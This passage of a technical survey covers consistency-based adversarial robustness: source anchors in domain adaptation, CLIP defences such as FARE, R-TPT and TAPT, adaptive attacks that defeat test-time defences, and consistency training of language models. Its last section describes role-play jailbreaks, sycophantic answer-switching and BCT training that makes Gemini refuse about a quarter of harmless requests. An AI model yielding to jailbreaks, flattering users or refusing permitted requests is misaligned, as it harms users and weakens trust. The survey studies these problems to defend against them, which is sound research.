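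CURDA is better evidence for the entanglement claim. On Amazon to Webcam, the TRADES penalty on target images roughly halved clean accuracy without fixed source anchors but did no harm with them, so a fixed reference can make the penalty safe. But CURDA's anchors come from labelled images and apply to clean target images as well as perturbed ones, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of a frozen reference from that of additional training on clean images either.

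### Clean references in earlier work

Agarwal, Paudel and colleagues had already used an ordinary model as the reference for robust adaptation in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation without Source Data* (2021), which Huang and colleagues do not cite. Agarwal and colleagues found that pseudo-labels from a non-robust model helped on both clean and perturbed images, and they report gains of more than 10% in accuracy over their baselines on four datasets.

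With labelled data, stronger tests support the use of a clean reference. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained a robust network so that its logits on a perturbed image matched an ordinary network's logits on the clean one. They compared a frozen reference with one that kept learning alongside the robust network. These are their results on CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD, with a budget of 0.031:

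| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| Frozen clean reference | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| Clean reference trained jointly | 66.29% | 34.30% |

The frozen and jointly trained references both improved clean and robust accuracy. Although errors on perturbed images could influence the jointly trained reference, it gave 4.1 points higher robust accuracy than the frozen one, with 1.4 points lower clean accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because the frozen reference was an ensemble of two networks and the jointly trained one was a small ResNet-18, but the larger reference did not make the student more robust. *AdaGAT* (2025) describes a similar result, in which a reference that learned from the robust network improved robustness despite its own lower clean accuracy.

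Joint training may not be safe on unlabelled target images, however. In Cui and colleagues' method, the reference also trains on true labels, which stop the robust network from pulling it too far from the right answers. A target-domain reference has no true labels to train on, so freezing it may still be the better choice.

Under AutoAttack, which gives a more realistic measure of the benefit, Cui and colleagues reached 70.03% clean and 27.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a jointly trained clean reference, compared with 56.50% and 26.87% for TRADES at weight 6. The reference raised clean accuracy by 13.5 points at about the same robustness, but robust accuracy was still 43 points below clean accuracy. DART (2025) supposedly reduces the gap to about three points on Office-31 without target labels.

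No independent retest of DART (2025) seems to have appeared by October 2026. Desale and colleagues compared their July 2026 method with ARTUDA, SRoUDA and DART (2024), but not DART (2025). A useful retest would run AutoAttack, using the student's own gradients, on target images the student had not trained on. To test the entanglement claim, it would also train a second student with the same losses and starting point, changing only the reference from the frozen teacher's clean prediction to the student's own.

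## Unlabelled consistency training of pretrained image-text and language models

A frozen clean model can also serve as the reference for a much larger network with no fixed list of classes. The usual example is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an image and a fitting description get similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a truck", and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task.

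### Keeping the original embedding

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) make the image encoder resistant to attack without using labels. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where φ is the encoder in training and φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original. This is the same kind of penalty as in the earlier sections. Ten PGD steps find the worst perturbation without a label, and the target is a frozen model's output for the clean image, as in DART (2025). FARE measures the change in the embedding instead of the class probabilities, so it doesn't need a list of classes.

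The maximum also covers the clean image, so the loss is at least the squared distance between that image's embeddings before and after training. The fixed target also prevents the model from collapsing to a constant output.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves by a distance m, its cosine similarity with any sentence changes by at most 2m divided by the embedding's length. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1. This guarantee is weak because CLIP divides the similarities by 0.01 before it computes probabilities, so a change of 0.1 could shift a class's score by 10.

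Training took two passes over the ImageNet photographs and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The comparison method, TeCoA, uses ordinary adversarial training with ImageNet's labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method used for training. The attacks were two of AutoAttack's components, run for 100 steps each.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
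|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training with labels helped TeCoA on ImageNet but hurt it on other datasets, because adjusting the encoder to separate ImageNet's classes distorts the embeddings that other classes depend on. FARE's clean accuracy on those other datasets was about 7 points higher than TeCoA's at either training budget, but it was still 6.1 points below the original CLIP's at the smaller budget and 12.0 points below at the larger one.

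Clean accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the smaller budget and 18.3% with the larger one. On STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, it fell from 99.3% to 98.5% and 96.0%, respectively. Training kept the embeddings of ImageNet's photographs from shifting, but this evidently didn't carry over to satellite images.

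FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes from one dataset, PCAM, a two-class set of medical images. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 was about 50% accurate on PCAM with or without an attack, as a classifier that always gave the same answer would be. Without PCAM, the two methods average 31.0% and 30.9%.

The results also depend on the network and the training images. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports results for a smaller CLIP model trained with FARE on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On a partly different set of 13 datasets, its clean accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 62.6% for the original model. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 was 4.1%. TeCoA had 35.6% clean accuracy and 8.5% under the same attack.

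FARE stays close to the original embeddings, so its encoder can replace CLIP's in a larger system without any retraining of the other parts. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They tried to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choice, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255 on 150 image-sentence pairs. The attack always worked with the original encoder and never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Switching to that FARE encoder also lowered LLaVA's average score on clean images from 76.2 to 65.0 across four captioning and question-answering tasks.

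*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) agrees that TeCoA overfits to its training classes, but brings text guidance back into training to improve on both methods.

### Adapting to each test image

FARE changes the encoder once, before use. Other methods keep the encoder fixed and adapt the model to each image as it arrives. They can do this by changing the prompt, the words around the class name in "a photo of a bus". The model represents these words as lists of numbers, which gradient descent can adjust.

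Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from 2022, makes randomly cropped and altered copies of the image, called views, and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the prompt to reduce the entropy of their average prediction. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, split this loss into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}H(p^b)+\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^b\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

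Here p^b is the prediction for view b and p̄ is the average over all B views. The first part is entropy minimisation, which VADA also uses. The second is a consistency penalty between views. If the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.3 in another, the loss is 0.67, of which 0.47 is entropy and 0.20 is disagreement. The consistency penalty resembles VAT's, but it uses random views, whereas VAT uses the worst perturbation within a size limit.

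Sheng and colleagues argue that the consistency penalty does harm when the image has already been attacked. Suppose an attacker has perturbed a photograph of a truck so that CLIP classifies it as a bus with high confidence. Cropping weakens the perturbation, so CLIP may still classify some cropped views as trucks, but the penalty pulls those predictions towards an average that includes the wrong answer. R-TPT therefore drops the penalty and minimises only the entropy of the prediction for each view. It then takes a weighted average of the predictions, giving less weight to views whose features are unlike those of the others, and almost none to the attacked original.

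They tested a mid-sized CLIP model with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 4, presumably on the 0–255 scale. Their results for one of eight datasets, which shows types of aircraft, list the same accuracy with and without an attack for every method, even undefended CLIP. This is probably a copying error. Averages over the other seven are:

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7% | 0.0% |
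| TPT | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain average over views | 63.4% | 35.2% |
| R-TPT | 66.4% | 43.7% |

R-TPT's robustness comes mostly from averaging predictions rather than from the unlabelled loss. With another CLIP model, on ImageNet and four of its variants, tuning the prompt with that loss but without averaging gave 0.7% accuracy under attack. Averaging without tuning gave 29.5%, or 33.4% with R-TPT's weights. Adding tuning to the weighted average raised accuracy under attack to 35.4% and raised clean accuracy slightly more, from 44.8% to 47.1%.

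Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, keep the consistency part. Their method, test-time adversarial prompt tuning, starts from prompts already trained on perturbed, labelled ImageNet images, so only the adaptation is label-free. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Make 63 random crops and flips, and keep the most confident 10% of the 64 views.
2. Compute the entropy of their average prediction, as in TPT.
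3. Add a loss for the difference between the views' features and stored ImageNet averages and variances. Half of this loss uses statistics from the adversarially trained prompts, and half uses statistics from ordinary ones.
4. Take one gradient step on the prompts, classify the image, and reset the prompts.

The prompts can be extra inputs to the image encoder, the text encoder or both. With separate prompts for each encoder, adaptation raised average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 17.2% to 53.8%, and clean accuracy by 10.4 points. These gains are over the same adversarially trained prompts without adaptation, not over ordinary CLIP, so the defence may still lower CLIP's own clean accuracy.

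Without any reset, the prompts carried over from image to image throughout the test, and robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 49.9% to 0.5%. Resetting them every 32 images increased robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 51.6%, but lowered the average on ten other datasets from 47.9% to 44.5%. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend a reset after every image, because an attacker could otherwise submit images that gradually corrupt the prompts.

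These methods shift computation from training to use. TAPT adds between 0.10 and 0.17 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds with 64 views on a consumer card. With 16 views it takes 0.20 seconds, but robust accuracy falls by about one point. In Su and Balogh's timings, 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with plain CLIP and 916 seconds with R-TPT, about 250 times as long.

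### Did the attacker know about the adaptation?

Sheng and colleagues computed every perturbation on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that real attackers can download the public model but don't know what defence someone has added. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for test-time defences of models like CLIP and follows it. These are therefore black-box attacks, which are a weaker test than the white-box attacks on FARE.

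TAPT assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters but perturbs the image before the prompt update. Its main tests include no attack designed to anticipate that update, and a result on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, suggests that this matters. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one set of fixed prompts from 61.7% to 53.2%, but TAPT's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.5%. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the prediction changes, so it can leave the image just across the decision boundary, where a small update to the prompts could restore the correct prediction.

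Earlier test-time defences did badly once attackers took the adaptation into account. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine were less robust than reported, and four weakened a model that was already robust. The robust accuracy of one defence fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%, and it took 518 times as long to run as the model without the defence.

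Su and Balogh ran a similar test on two defences for CLIP. The first, test-time counterattacks (TTC), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), perturbs the incoming image again to move its embedding away from where the attacker put it. On six datasets, its accuracy was 16.5% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 1.3% against one who knew about it. The second, Su and Balogh's own ATAC, compares the image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies and uses the average difference to correct the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2% when the attacker knew about it. Su and Balogh did not run such an attack on R-TPT or TAPT, so it is unknown how much of those methods' robustness would survive.

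An earlier warning came from ATAC, whose average accuracy over 13 datasets was 60.2% on clean images and 80.9% under ordinary PGD. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. According to Su and Balogh, PGD uses the true label to push the embedding directly away from the right class, so the direction of the push reveals that class and the defence can reverse the push. When they aimed the attack at a particular wrong class instead, average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

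*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) varies how strongly its defence alters different parts of the image, to preserve the details that distinguish similar classes. *SS-TPT* (2026) uses the stability of each view to guide both the tuning and the final prediction. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing training-free defences weaken sharply as attacks get stronger. It decides whether to correct an image by measuring how much predictions change under added noise, so it uses consistency as a detector and not as a training loss.

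### Consistency between prompts to a language model

Language models have a comparable weakness. A model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play, an attack called a jailbreak. It may also answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user says they prefer it, which is called sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trains models to treat the manipulated prompt like the plain one.

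They compare two losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, first records the model's response y to the plain prompt. It then trains the model to give that response to the manipulated prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares internal activations instead:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid x_{\text{manipulated}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{ACT}}=\operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{manipulated}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|_2^2$$

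Here h is the activation at layer l for token t (a word or part of one), and θ₀ are the model's parameters before training. BCT resembles adversarial training with fixed pseudo-labels, except that each label is a whole response instead of a class name. ACT resembles FARE because a frozen copy of the model supplies the target activations. ACT compares activations only at the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

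Both losses have the same target as the penalty, but their manipulations come from a collection of templates and inserted text rather than from a search for the worst case.

Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured sycophancy by how often a model resisted a wrong suggestion on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 resisted 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its accuracy on questions without a suggestion rose slightly. Gemini resisted 86.0% of the time before training, 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT, but its accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT.

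For jailbreaks, they kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but answered the manipulated one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with on two test sets, and the share of harmless requests it answered on two others. "Older model's responses" means ordinary training on refusals from the previous generation of the same model family.

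| Model and training | Harmful, ClearHarm | Harmful, WildguardTest | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
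| BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Older model's responses | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

BCT nearly eliminated Gemini's harmful compliance on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. This is probably because every training target is a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data almost perfectly, much as a constant classifier satisfies a consistency penalty. The usual remedy is to include harmless requests with helpful answers, but Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods alone. Some of their other BCT settings reduced harmful compliance less but preserved more helpfulness.

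The harmless test requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate for everyday requests should be much lower. The two sets are also small, with 86 and 105 requests, and the scores measure only whether the model answered, not how well. Gemini may also have lost some general knowledge. After BCT against jailbreaks, its MMLU accuracy was 85.4%, almost 5 points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiment, though the scores are comparable only if the two tests were the same. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed no such loss.

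It is also unclear how much the model's own responses matter. Training Gemini on refusals from the older model led to slightly more harmful compliance than BCT but preserved more helpfulness. For the large Gemma 3, it led to less harmful compliance than BCT but preserved less helpfulness.

In the sycophancy experiments on a small Gemma 3 model, training for consistent outputs (BCT) moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training for consistent activations (ACT) barely reduced BCT's loss. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer without processing the prompts the same way.

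The text manipulations here have no equivalent of the perturbation budget, which defines every change an attacker may make to an image. The 2.9% was measured on a particular set of jailbreaks, some of which the model had seen in training, so it is weak evidence of how well the trained model would resist an attacker who searches for new ones against it. This makes it closer to the test-time results for CLIP than to the white-box tests of FARE.

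As with images, the training also spreads any mistake in the clean response, such as complying with a harmful request. Irpan and colleagues prevented this by filtering out such examples, but that requires judging each response, which brings back some of the supervision the method was meant to avoid.

Changing a few pixel values almost never changes the correct label of an image, but adding a sentence to a prompt can change the right answer. A model should ignore a user's stated preference for answer B when working out a sum, but not "I'm allergic to nuts" when suggesting a recipe. The loss would train the model to ignore either sentence, so a person has to decide which additions are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.
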